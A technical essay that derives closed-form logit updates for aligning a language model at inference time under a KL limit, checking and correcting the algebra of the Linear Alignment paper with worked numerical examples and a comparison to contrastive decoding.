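# Aligning a language model in one inference step: closed-form updates under a limit on divergence from the base model

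## Background: preferences, next-token distributions and the limit on divergence

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to each piece of text that could come next. A model trained only to imitate existing text continues a prompt as such text usually would, which is often not what the user wants. Developers therefore train it further on people's preferences, which changes its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output.

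Another family of methods leaves the weights unchanged and shifts the next-token probabilities while the model is writing. The shift follows a direction that represents some preference ("explain this to a child", "avoid harmful advice"), and its size is limited. *Linear Alignment* (Gao, Ge and colleagues, 2024) proposes to do this in "one single inference step", with no training and no human ratings. If that works, users can add a new preference by writing a sentence, without retraining the model.

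### Logits, probabilities and policies

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of usually tens of thousands of tokens or more. The context is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far. A forward pass, which is one run of the network over the context, produces a score called a logit for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

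Suppose a child has asked how plants eat, the answer so far reads "Plants make their food from", and the vocabulary holds only three tokens. Logits of 2.0 for "carbon", 1.3 for "light" and 0.2 for "sunshine" give probabilities of about 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Only the differences between logits matter, so adding 5 to all three leaves the probabilities unchanged. The software draws one token at random with these probabilities, appends it to the context and repeats the process until it draws a token that marks the end.

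In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, a policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. A language model is a policy in which the situation is the context and the action is the next token. One can also treat the entire response as a single action, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes as the usual choice when people train on preferences. Both views describe the same model, since the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, but they lead to different optimisation problems.

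### Four ways of using preferences

Training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce good example answers token by token. The resulting model normally serves as the reference for all later steps. Here, "base model" means this unmodified reference model, even though it has often had a good deal of training already.

People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model, a network that gives a response a single score, to their choices. The standard assumption (the Bradley–Terry model) is that the difference between two scores determines how often people prefer one response to the other. Under this assumption, people prefer a response with a one-point lead about 73% of the time.

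Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) uses the reward model for reinforcement learning. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and PPO adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. It also clips each adjustment so that one round cannot move the policy far from the previous round's policy. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (Takakura, Wachi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this clipping from the penalty on distance from the base model.

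*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Training raises the probability of the preferred response against the rejected one, with both measured relative to the base model.

Best-of-N changes no weights at all. The base model writes N responses, a reward model scores them, and the user gets the top one.

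### The shared objective and its solution

PPO and DPO are two routes to the same target. Write π for the new policy, π₀ for the base model, r(y) for the reward of an output y, and β for a positive number that somebody has to choose. The target is the policy that maximises

expected reward under π − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where the KL divergence is the average log-ratio of the two probabilities under the new policy:

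KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same, and it grows large when π assigns substantial probability to outputs that were improbable under π₀. It is measured in nats when natural logarithms are used. A large β keeps the policy close to the base model.

This problem has an exact solution. *Learning When to Think* (2026) sets out the usual derivation. Add a multiplier λ to enforce that the probabilities sum to 1, differentiate with respect to each π(y), and set the result to zero:

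r(y) − β · ( log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) + 1 ) + λ = 0

Since λ and β are the same for every y, the log-ratio must equal r(y)/β plus a constant. Hence

π(y) = π₀(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z, with Z = Σ π₀(y) · exp( r(y)/β )

This is the tilted distribution, obtained by multiplying the base probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with reward and rescaling the results to sum to 1. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof that it maximizes the objective. For any policy π, the objective equals β · log Z minus β times the KL divergence from π to the tilted distribution. The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π is the tilted distribution.

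The formula long predates its use in language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it through the Gibbs distribution of statistical physics and control theory in the 2000s, and notes that work on language models largely rediscovered it.

In the plant example, the reader is a child, so we give "carbon" a reward of 0, "light" 1 and "sunshine" 2. We also set β = 1. The three weights are then 0.6 × 1 = 0.60, 0.3 × 2.72 = 0.82 and 0.1 × 7.39 = 0.74. They add up to Z = 2.15, and dividing each weight by Z gives the β = 1 row below.

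| Policy | carbon | light | sunshine | Expected reward | KL from base (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Tilted, β = 4 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.62 | 0.02 |
| Tilted, β = 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| Tilted, β = 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 1.59 | 1.06 |
| Always "sunshine" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.30 |

At β = 1, the objective equals 0.50 for the base model, 0.77 for the tilted distribution and −0.30 for always writing "sunshine". The tilt adds r(y)/β to each logit, so 2.0, 1.3 and 0.2 become 2.0, 2.3 and 2.2. Changing the logits can therefore, in principle, maximize the training objective exactly, provided one knows what to add.

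DPO solves the formula for the reward, which gives r(y) = β · log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) + β · log Z. Comparing two responses to the same prompt cancels the Z term and leaves a loss that involves only the policy and the base model.

### Why anyone limits the distance

A reward model is a network fitted to a finite set of comparisons, so its reward doesn't exactly match what people want. If it did, the last row of the table would be the right answer. Rafailov and colleagues say the KL term keeps the policy near the outputs on which the reward model is accurate and stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

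As optimisation moves a model away from its initial policy, output quality rises and then falls in a fairly regular way. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) compared the score of the reward model under optimisation with that of a separate "gold" reward model, which stood in for true preferences. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed d · (a − b · log d), where a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at log d = a/b − 1, and optimising beyond that point makes the output worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve fits DPO and its relatives, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality. These methods train no separate reward model, so dropping it doesn't remove the problem. A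 preference direction that comes from a written instruction is also a proxy, and I see no reason in these results to expect it to avoid the problem.

In the 2022 work, however, adding a KL penalty raised the proxy reward score at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score. This suggests that the policy's divergence from the base model matters, and that the penalty is just one way to limit it.

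The other reason to limit divergence is that nearly everything useful about the model, from grammar to facts, is already in the base distribution, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes that distribution as a language prior. Lambert reports some direct evidence from experiments by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, in which the loss of earlier abilities after fine-tuning closely tracked the KL divergence between the old and new policies (R² = 0.96). Those experiments changed the model's weights, whereas a method that only edits logits can be switched off and so erases nothing. While it is on, though, it can still push a correct answer below a wrong one.

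Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, point out that KL in this direction favours concentrating on a few likely outputs, which reduces diversity. They derive corresponding solutions for several other divergences.

### Penalty or hard limit, token or response

The objective above penalises divergence from the base model. One can instead limit the divergence, maximising expected reward subject to KL(π ‖ π₀) ≤ κ. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) proves that the solution is again the tilted distribution, with β chosen so that the divergence equals κ. In the example, a limit of 0.30 nats and a penalty with β = 1 give the same row. The exception is a limit loose enough to allow pure reward maximisation, here 2.30 nats or more.

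The two forms respond differently when the scale of the reward changes. If every reward in the example doubles while β stays at 1, the policy moves to the β = 0.5 row, more than three times as far from the base model. Under a hard limit of 0.30, the policy would not change. Kallus's budget applies to the average over contexts, so some prompts can use more of it than others. A separate limit for each context would need a separate β for each.

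The limit on divergence can apply to each next-token distribution or to the whole response. The KL divergence of a whole response is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over the texts that the new policy generates, so a limit of 0.01 nats per token permits about 5 nats over 512 tokens. Keeping each next-token distribution close to the base model's therefore only weakly limits the divergence of long responses.

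The rewards do not match either, because a reward model scores finished responses, not individual tokens. The tilted distribution over finished responses cannot be computed in practice, because Z then sums over every text the model could write. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) approximates this distribution by drawing 8,192 responses per prompt and reweighting them. For the next token, Z sums over the vocabulary, which the softmax does anyway. But each token then needs its own score, given by the value function, Q: the expected total reward after choosing that token in a given context. "Carbon" might lead to a clearer explanation than "sunshine", and a score for the word alone would not reflect that. Most of the difficulty in token-level alignment is in obtaining Q or a substitute for it.

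### Three places to intervene

The standard way to align a language model is to change its weights. In *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2025) write that this may overwrite knowledge from pretraining, takes data and computing power, and requires access that the owners of closed models do not give. They acknowledge in a footnote that training small adapters avoids much of the computation.

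Choosing the best of N sampled responses leaves the model unchanged but changes the distribution of responses the user receives. If the three tokens are treated as complete answers, best-of-4 returns "carbon", "light" and "sunshine" with probabilities 0.13, 0.53 and 0.34. Its expected reward is 1.21 at a divergence of 0.52 nats, while a tilted distribution would need about 0.47 nats for the same reward. N gives rough control over the divergence. The method requires N full responses for each one returned, and a reward model whose errors the selection can exploit. How serious this is depends on how performance is measured. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) argues that earlier criticism relied on expected true reward, and that by win rate in pairwise comparisons it is the earlier alternatives to best-of-N that are provably suboptimal.

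The remaining place to apply a preference is the next-token distribution. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) distinguishes methods that modify logits while generating a single continuation from tree searches, which explore many continuations and so need more computation. Modifying logits requires access to them, so it suits open models better than closed ones. Writing the preference into the prompt doesn't require this access, which makes prompting the easier alternative that any logit method has to beat.

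### What "single-step" means

A single-step method updates the logits once per token, not once per response. At each token, it computes the base logits and a preference direction, moves the logits once along that direction, and samples. It then adds the new token to the context and repeats the process, so a 300-token answer involves 300 updates. Amulet, one of the methods that *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) reviews, instead treats each token as a small online learning problem and refines the distribution repeatedly before sampling.

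Each step usually takes roughly twice the computation of an ordinary inference step, because finding the direction of the update requires a second forward pass, although the two passes can run in parallel. Because each altered token becomes part of the context for the next, a series of small changes can produce a very different text.

Linear Alignment gave this class of methods its name. Gao and colleagues observe that preference training is meant to control what a model writes, and that adjusting parameters is only a means to that end. Their method runs the same model with and without a principle prompt, which is a written description of the wanted behaviour such as "The user is a child". It takes the difference between the two runs as the preference direction and adds a multiple of it to the base logits. In their example, the prompt alone barely changes a list of famous mathematicians,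 while the amplified difference turns the list into something one might tell a child. They derive the update from a hard limit on divergence at each token, replacing the true value function with a first-order approximation. In their experiments, they set the step size by hand and judge the divergence afterwards from the generated text.

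## The derivation of the closed-form update

Under a limit on KL divergence, the exact optimum adds r(y)/β to each logit, which requires a score for every token in the vocabulary. Gao and colleagues instead work out the direction in which expected reward rises fastest as the logits change, and how far they can move in that direction within the limit. The argument comes from reinforcement learning on simulated robots, where its simplifying assumptions are easier to defend than for words.

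### Trust regions

The advantage of an action is its value Q minus the average Q of the actions the current policy would take in the same situation, so better-than-average actions have positive advantages. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) starts from the identity that the expected reward of a new policy equals that of the old one plus the sum of the advantages the new policy collects, measured under the old policy.

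The sum is hard to maximise because a new policy also reaches new situations. Schulman and colleagues therefore average over the situations that the old policy visits. At the old policy, this surrogate objective has the same value and the same gradient as the true one, so any sufficiently small step that improves the surrogate also improves the policy. To find out how small the step must be, they prove a bound:

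true reward ≥ surrogate − C · (largest KL divergence in any situation)

where C grows with the largest advantage and with how far ahead rewards count. Maximising the right-hand side in each round guarantees that the policy never gets worse. In practice a penalty as heavy as C permits only tiny steps, so they replace it with a hard limit, KL ≤ δ, on the average divergence. The region inside the limit is the trust region. They set δ to 0.01 in all their locomotion experiments.

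Here the divergence is KL(π₀ ‖ π), the reverse of the order used for language models. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that the guarantee still holds because both versions bound the same distance between the policies.

Replacing the surrogate with its tangent and the KL divergence with a quadratic function then gives a formula for the step, the natural policy gradient. This is the ordinary gradient multiplied by the inverse of the Fisher matrix, which measures how strongly each change in the parameters affects the probabilities. Limiting the squared length of the parameter change instead gives the ordinary gradient, so the choice of distance affects the direction of the step as well as its length.

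Schulman and colleagues also compared their method, which enforces the KL limit at every update, with a natural gradient that uses a fixed multiplier. They tried multipliers spaced by factors of three and kept the best. The fixed-multiplier version did well on the two easier tasks but never learned to make a simulated hopper or walker move forward, while their method learned both. This is some reason to be wary of choosing a step size without regard to the resulting KL, although the experiment involved many rounds of training and no language tasks.

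### A closed form for continuous actions

A robot's action is a list of numbers, such as the torque at each joint. In *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic*, Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues (2019) use a Gaussian policy, which draws actions from a bell curve with mean μ₀ and a spread described by the covariance Σ. To make the robot explore promising actions, they shift the policy towards actions with a high optimistic estimate of Q, subject to KL ≤ δ.

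They replace Q with its tangent at μ₀. Writing g for the gradient there, the quantity to maximise is gᵀμ plus a constant. The best covariance turns out to be the old one, and two Gaussians with the same covariance have a KL divergence of exactly ½(μ − μ₀)ᵀΣ⁻¹(μ − μ₀). The problem is then to maximise a linear function inside an ellipsoid. Subtract λ times the constraint, differentiate, and set the result to zero, which gives μ − μ₀ = Σg/λ. Since a linear function reaches its maximum on the boundary, the constraint holds with equality and fixes λ:

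μ = μ₀ + √(2δ) · Σg / √(gᵀΣg)

Quadrupling the limit doubles the length of the step. Ciosek and colleagues also treat deterministic policies, for which KL divergence is unusable. They instead limit half the squared distance between the base policy's action and the updated policy's action, and the step becomes √(2δ) · g/‖g‖.

In the experiments, they took the direction of the update from the theory but tuned its length, √(2δ), directly. The search settled on 6.86 in one training setup and 3.69 in another, which correspond to KL limits of about 23.5 and 6.8 nats. The larger limit moves the mean almost seven of the policy's own standard deviations, although the tangent is a good approximation only near μ₀.

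Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Policy Improvement Operators*, adapt the idea to offline reinforcement learning, where a policy has to learn from recorded data alone. Estimates of Q are often far too high for actions that the data do not contain, so the new policy should stay close to the recorded behaviour. Li and colleagues fit a Gaussian π₀ to that behaviour and choose a single new action μ, subject to −log π₀(μ) ≤ δ. For a Gaussian this reads

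½(μ − μ₀)ᵀΣ⁻¹(μ − μ₀) + log Z ≤ δ

where Z is the constant that makes the density integrate to 1. The step has the same direction as before, and its length factor is √(2 log τ), with log τ = δ − log Z. The number τ has a plain meaning: the chosen action is τ times less probable, in density, than the mean. With τ = 1 the action doesn't move. Li and colleagues warn that a large τ can carry it to where the data give no support and the tangent is no longer accurate. They too tune τ by experiment.

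### From actions to logits

Gao and colleagues apply this argument to a language model at a single context. They want to maximise the expected Q of the next token while keeping the new distribution within δ of the base model's, and they treat the whole vector of logits, μ, as the action.

The derivation first replaces the value with its linear approximation around the base logits μ₀, which leaves gᵀμ to maximise. The paper describes μ first as the model's output distribution and then as its logits. The difference matters because expected Q, the sum of each token's probability times its Q, is already linear in the probabilities. The linearisation is an approximation only because the softmax that maps logits to probabilities is nonlinear.

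Next they choose a distance. They ask that it be non-negative, that it depend on the size of the move but not on its direction, and that it grow with that size. They measure size with a p-norm, which raises the absolute value of each entry to the power p, adds the results and takes the p-th root. With p = 2 this is ordinary length. They then write down a density over logit vectors that falls off with distance from μ₀:

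exp( −φ · ‖μ − μ₀‖ₚᵖ ) / Z

Here φ is a positive number that may depend on the base logits, and Z is the normaliser of this density, unrelated to the Z of the tilted distribution. Limiting the negative logarithm of the density, as Li and colleagues do, gives

φ · ‖μ − μ₀‖ₚᵖ + log Z ≤ δ

In the robot setting, the density described recorded actions, so a low density meant that the data contained few similar actions. A language model computes exactly one logit vector for each context, so there is no set of vectors for the density to describe. Nothing in the model determines φ or Z, and together with δ they set a single free parameter, the radius of a ball around the base logits.

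The last step is to solve for μ. Gao and colleagues form the Lagrangian, differentiate it, and use the constraint to eliminate the multiplier, as Ciosek and colleagues did.

### Checking the published algebra

For a maximum, the Lagrangian must subtract the constraint:

gᵀμ − λ · ( φ · ‖μ − μ₀‖₂² + log Z − δ )

Gao and colleagues print a plus sign in front of the multiplier. With a non-negative multiplier, that sign would send the step against the gradient, but their final formula has the right direction. Setting the derivative to zero gives g = 2λφ(μ − μ₀), so the step is parallel to g. The constraint holds with equality, so the squared length of the step is (δ − log Z)/φ. Hence

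μ = μ₀ + √( (δ − log Z)/φ ) · g/‖g‖₂

The published formula (equations 10 and 20) uses the reciprocal of this factor. If φ = 1 and loosening the limit raises δ − log Z from 4 to 9, the correct step grows from 2 to 3, but the printed step shrinks from 0.50 to 0.33. The printed step goes to infinity as the permitted region shrinks to a point.

For p = 2, the paper's equation 18 gives the squared distance moved as (δ − log Z)/φ, which contradicts the printed result. Substituting the multiplier (equation 19) into the general solution (equation 17) also produces the correct factor, so the error probably occurred in the final simplification. The earlier works confirm this. In the table, Σ is the identity matrix and p = 2.

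| Derivation | Limit on the move d = μ − μ₀ | Length of the step |
|---|---|---|
| Ciosek and colleagues, single-action policy | ½‖d‖² ≤ δ | √(2δ) |
| Li and colleagues | ½‖d‖² + log Z ≤ δ | √(2(δ − log Z)) |
| Gao and colleagues, corrected | φ‖d‖² + log Z ≤ δ | √((δ − log Z)/φ) |
| Gao and colleagues, as printed | φ‖d‖² + log Z ≤ δ | √(φ/(δ − log Z)) |

The corrected row reduces to the row for Li and colleagues when φ = ½, and to the first row when φ = ½ and log Z = 0.

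For values of p other than 2, the formula needs a second correction. The general solution moves each logit in the direction of its gradient entry gᵢ by

R · ( |gᵢ| / ‖g‖_q )^(1/(p−1)), with R = ( (δ − log Z)/φ )^(1/p) and q = p/(p − 1)

The correct normaliser is the dual norm, ‖g‖_q, but the published formula divides by the Euclidean norm for every p. The two agree only when p = 2 or for special gradients, such as one with a single non-zero entry. For a gradient with 32,000 entries of equal size, the published formula gives a step about 2.4 times the limit when p = 4 and only about 3% of the limit when p = 1.5. At p = 1 the exponent is undefined, and the true solution puts the whole move on the token with the largest gradient entry.

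None of this affects the reported experiments, because Gao and colleagues set the step size by hand. They did so because they found it difficult to tell how much a given update changes the output distribution. The correction matters to anyone who wants to choose δ and compute the step size from it.

Under a hard limit, the step always ends on the boundary, so it has the same length at every token, however strongly the preference bears on that token. If a penalty replaces the limit, the solution becomes g/(2λφ) for a fixed λ, and the step is short where the gradient is small. In practice, adding a fixed multiple of the raw difference in logits, with the guidance strength w as the multiple, corresponds to the penalty. The algorithm that Gao and colleagues print normalises the difference first, which corresponds to the hard limit.

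### What a ball of logits limits

The derivation promises an optimum under a divergence constraint, but what it constrains is the length of the logit change. To compare the two, write d for the change in the logits and A for the log of the sum of their exponentials. The KL divergence is then exactly

KL(π ‖ π₀) = A(μ₀) − A(μ₀ + d) + Σ π(i) · dᵢ

When d is small, the first-order terms cancel. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, work out what remains for changes that come from a model's last hidden layer. The same calculation applied directly to logits gives

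KL(π ‖ π₀) ≈ ½ · Var(d)

where the variance is over tokens drawn from the base distribution. In matrix form it is ½ · dᵀFd, with F the Fisher matrix of the softmax. To this order, KL(π₀ ‖ π) has the same value.

So the KL divergence caused by changing a logit depends on the probability of its token, but the length of the change does not. For example, suppose a common token has base probability 0.5 and a rare one has base probability 0.001, and we raise the logit of one of them while leaving every other logit unchanged. In each row below, the two changes have the same length but different KL divergences, given in nats.

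| Rise in logit | Common: new probability | KL | ½ · Var(d) | Rare: new probability | KL | ½ · Var(d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.030 | 0.031 | 0.0016 | 0.00018 | 0.00012 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.0073 | 0.0083 | 0.0020 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.69 | 8.0 | 0.75 | 4.6 | 0.032 |

At a rise of 0.5, changing the common token produces about 170 times as much KL as changing the rare one. At 2 it produces about 40 times as much, but by 8 the rare token produces nearly seven times as much as the common one. As a token approaches certainty, its KL approaches the negative logarithm of its base probability, which is 0.69 nats for the common token and 6.9 for the rare one. The common token's KL therefore levels off early, while the rare token's keeps growing.

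At a rise of 8, the local approximation overstates the KL divergence for the common token twelvefold and understates it for the rare token by a factor of more than 140. For rare tokens, it is already nearly 30% too low at a rise of 0.5. Anyone who uses the approximation to set a KL limit should check the exact value, which takes little compute when both sets of logits are available.

Limiting the length of the logit change still limits the KL divergence. Entesari and colleagues prove that both the exact divergence and its local approximation are at most half the squared length of that change. A step of length 2 therefore produces a divergence of at most 2 nats at any token. In the table, a step of this length produces only 0.33 or 0.0083 nats, so the bound is loose. Over a 500-token answer, it permits up to 1,000 nats.

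The length of the logit difference also includes changes that have no effect, such as adding the same number to every logit. If one run of a model gives each of 32,000 logits a value 0.1 higher than another run does, that shared difference has a length of about 18 but adds nothing to the KL divergence. Dividing by the total length would then shrink the part of the change that does affect the text. Subtracting the average difference before normalising prevents this.

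### The gradient in KL geometry is the tilted distribution

The choice of distance also determines which tokens the update favours. For a softmax policy, the gradient of expected Q with respect to a token's logit is the token's probability times its advantage. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) derives this formula with an additional factor for how often the policy visits the context, which is the same for all tokens in that context. A rare token therefore has a small gradient entry even if its advantage is large.

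In the plant example, "carbon", "light" and "sunshine" had probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. With these rewards as Q, the average is 0.5 and the gradient entries are −0.30, 0.15 and 0.15. The plain gradient raises "light" and "sunshine" equally, although "sunshine" has twice the reward. Following this gradient until the KL divergence reaches 0.30 nats gives an expected reward of 0.97, compared with 1.06 for the tilted distribution at the same divergence.

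The problem is worse when a token is rarer. Suppose a common token has probability 0.5, a rare one 0.001, and a third token the remaining 0.499. The first two have Q = 1, and the third has Q = 0. A plain gradient step of length 2 raises the common token's probability to 0.94 and cuts the rare token's to less than half its original value. A tilt with the same KL divergence, 0.48 nats, nearly doubles the rare token's probability. Expected reward is about 0.94 either way, so comparing average rewards would not reveal that the plain step made the output less varied for no gain.

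In the same case, the linear approximation is accurate at a length of 0.2, where it predicts a gain in expected reward of 0.071 and the actual gain is 0.070. It fails at a length of 2, where it predicts an expected reward of 1.21, which is higher than the reward of the best token.

Now limit the local KL divergence instead of the length. The problem is to maximise gᵀd subject to ½ · dᵀFd ≤ κ, and its solution satisfies Fd = c·g for some positive number c. Written out for one token, this is

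π₀(i) · ( dᵢ − average of d ) = c · π₀(i) · ( Qᵢ − average of Q )

where both averages are over the base distribution. The probabilities cancel, which leaves dᵢ = c · Qᵢ plus a constant that softmax ignores. The new policy is then

π(i) = π₀(i) · exp( c · Qᵢ ) / Z

This is the tilted distribution with β = 1/c. It is also the natural policy gradient that Schulman and colleagues derived from their trust region, applied to logits. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives the same formula and identifies it with multiplicative weights, a standard update in online learning. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the policy, so the Fisher matrix has no inverse and the derivation in that paper uses a pseudoinverse. According to *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient* (2026), a finite step never reduces a token's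 probability to zero, and as the step grows without bound, the policy approaches always choosing the token with the highest Q.

So a single step in KL geometry produces exactly one of the tilted distributions, even though it started from a linear objective and a quadratic limit. The approximation affects only which tilted distribution the step produces. In the plant example, the local formula with a budget of 0.30 nats gives β = 0.87, but the actual divergence at that β is 0.40 nats. The value that meets the budget exactly is β = 1, which can be found with a short numerical search.

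The many small changes from applying the tilt at every token can't add up to a lower expected reward if the tilt uses the base model's true Q. The tilt shifts probability towards tokens with higher Q, so the average advantage is non-negative in every situation, for every positive β. By the identity of Schulman and colleagues, a new policy that meets this condition has an expected reward at least as high as the old policy's. With the true Q, no limit on divergence is needed to prevent harm. When Q is only an estimate, Schulman and colleagues expect some situations with negative average advantage to be unavoidable, and limiting the divergence contains the damage from those errors.

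Gao and colleagues have no estimate of Q for each token, and use the prompt contrast in place of g. That contrast is a difference between logits, so it lacks the π₀(i) factor in the plain gradient. If it is roughly proportional to Q, adding it to the base logits produces a tilt, which is a better update than the one they derived.

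## Estimating the preference direction from a prompt

In the derivation, the preference direction is the gradient of the value function. Estimating this gradient normally requires preference data and a reward model. Gao and colleagues instead estimate it by comparing the model's output with and without a written principle.

### From the value function to two runs of the model

They borrow from DPO the idea that a model's own probabilities can serve as a reward. A token's score under a preference τ is the probability that the model gives it when τ is part of the input. If the user wants the preference τ*, the tokens to favour are those that score higher under τ* than under other preferences. Equation 11 of the paper accordingly sets

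gradient of Q = average over τ of [ π(τ*) − π(τ) ]

where π(τ) is the next-token distribution with τ in the input, and the average covers the preferences that users might have in this context. Gao and colleagues introduce this as a definition and do not derive it from a separate account of Q.

Nobody can run the model on every possible preference, and equation 12 removes the need to. By the law of total probability, averaging the distributions over all preferences gives the distribution with no preference stated, so

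gradient of Q = π(with τ*) − π(without)

The averaging step is exact for a consistent probability model, but a language model may not be one. A chat model given no principle answers in the default style its developers trained into it, which is not an average of the styles its users might want. The difference then combines a shift towards the principle with a shift away from that default style.

### The algorithm

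Algorithm 1 repeats the following steps until the model draws the token that ends the response:

1. Run the model on the context alone to get the logits μ₁, and on the principle followed by the context to get μ₂.
2. Subtract to get the prompt contrast, μ₂ − μ₁.
3. Divide the contrast by its length.
4. Add a multiple of the result to the base logits, using the closed-form update.
5. Draw a token from the new distribution, with whatever sampling settings the user has chosen.
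6. Append that token to both contexts.

The last step keeps the two runs comparable, so that only the principle differs between them. If each run continued with its own text, they would soon be in the middle of different sentences, and the difference between their logits would reflect those sentences as well as the principle. However, the shared continuation means that the unprompted run is conditioned on text it would probably not have generated. Once the answer has opened with "Wow!", even the unprompted run is likely to continue in a childlike tone, so the contrast shrinks.

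For the tests on general preferences, Gao and colleagues asked GPT-4 what style people generally prefer and condensed its answers by hand into a short set of instructions. The model was to avoid factual errors, refuse dangerous requests with an explanation, stay on topic and add helpful background. The method needs no ratings, but whoever writes the instructions still decides which preferences the direction represents.

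### Probabilities in the equation, logits in the algorithm

Equation 12 subtracts probabilities, while the algorithm subtracts logits. These give different directions. Write ratio(i) for token i's probability with the principle divided by its probability without it. The difference in probabilities is then

π₀(i) · ( ratio(i) − 1 )

Adding a principle to the prompt changes token i's probability by π₀(i)(ratio(i) − 1), where π₀(i) is its probability under the base model and ratio(i) is its probability with the principle divided by π₀(i). The ratio averages exactly 1 under the base model, so this change is the plain gradient of expected Q when Q equals the ratio. Like every plain gradient, it has small entries for rare tokens. The difference in logits has no π₀(i) factor, because it equals log ratio(i) plus a constant that softmax ignores. For example, suppose a principle raises a rare token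 from 0.001 to 0.010 and a common one from 0.500 to 0.509. Both probabilities rise by 0.009, but the log-ratios are 2.30 for the rare token and 0.018 for the common one.

When the principle has a small effect, ratio(i) − 1 is close to log ratio(i), so the algorithm's contrast approximates the KL-geometry form of equation 12.

Neither version determines how large a step to take. Equation 12 is also the gradient of the average log-probability that the new distribution gives to tokens drawn from the prompted model. This objective peaks when the new distribution equals the prompted one, at a guidance strength of 1, whereas maximising the expected ratio favours ever larger steps. The two objectives have the same gradient at the base model, so only experiments can justify amplifying a prompt beyond its ordinary effect.

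### A worked example

Suppose a user asks for some famous mathematicians, the principle is "The user is a child", and the answer's first token can be "Some", "Wow" or "Here". The logits of these tokens are 2, 1 and 0 without the principle and 1.8, 1.4 and 0 with it, so the contrast is −0.2, 0.4 and 0.

| Update | New logits | "Some" | "Wow" | "Here" | KL from base (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
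| Base model (w = 0) | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Prompt alone (w = 1) | 1.8, 1.4, 0 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Guidance, w = 3 | 1.4, 2.2, 0 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| Normalised step of length 3 | 0.66, 3.68, 0 | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 1.09 |

With the prompt alone, "Some" is still the most likely opening. Tripling the contrast makes "Wow" more than twice as likely as "Some". It also raises the KL divergence almost tenfold, which is consistent with the local approximation, where the divergence grows with the square of the step.

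The printed algorithm divides the contrast by its length, about 0.45, and multiplies the result by 3, which amounts to a guidance strength of 6.7.

At another position in the answer, the principle may hardly matter. If the base logits are the same but the principle changes them only to 1.98, 1.04 and 0, guidance with w = 3 gives probabilities of 0.63, 0.28 and 0.09, at a divergence of 0.003 nats. The normalised step still gives 0.05, 0.93 and 0.02, because dividing by the contrast's length discards its size, which is ten times smaller here. The effective guidance strength is now 67, so a difference of 0.04 in one logit, which might be noise, almost determines the token. Normalising inflates the contrast wherever the principle hardly matters, which could be most positions in a long answer.

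The absolute numbers differ in a real vocabulary because small changes to every token add up in the length. If the principle typically changes each of 32,000 logits by 0.1, a normalised step of length 3 has a guidance strength of only 0.17. This step would be much weaker than the prompt alone, but still too strong at positions the principle doesn't affect relative to those it does.

The published experiments probably used the raw difference, without normalisation. Gao and colleagues report the best accuracy on their personal-preference test at a step size of about 3. With normalisation, a step of that size would match the prompt's own effect only if the principle typically changed each logit by less than 0.017, which seems too little for a sentence describing the user. Anyone who reuses the step size should first check whether the released code normalises the difference.

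### Contrastive decoding

Generating text from the difference between two next-token distributions predates Linear Alignment. *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) compares a large "expert" model with a small "amateur" model. Small models are more prone to repetition and drifting off topic, so choosing tokens to which the expert assigns a higher probability than the amateur does should avoid those faults. The method scores each token by the expert's log-probability minus the amateur's and searches for the text with the highest total.

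By itself, this score can select absurd tokens. When the correct continuation was "1961", the token "NetMessage" had a probability of only 3 × 10⁻⁹ under the expert and 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ under the amateur, yet its contrast of 10.6 was the highest in the vocabulary. The score can also undervalue a correct token when both models give it a high probability. After "unic", each gives the fragment that completes "unicorn" a probability of about 0.99, so its contrast is close to zero. Li, Holtzman and colleagues therefore discard every token whose probability under the expert is less than a tenth of the top token's.

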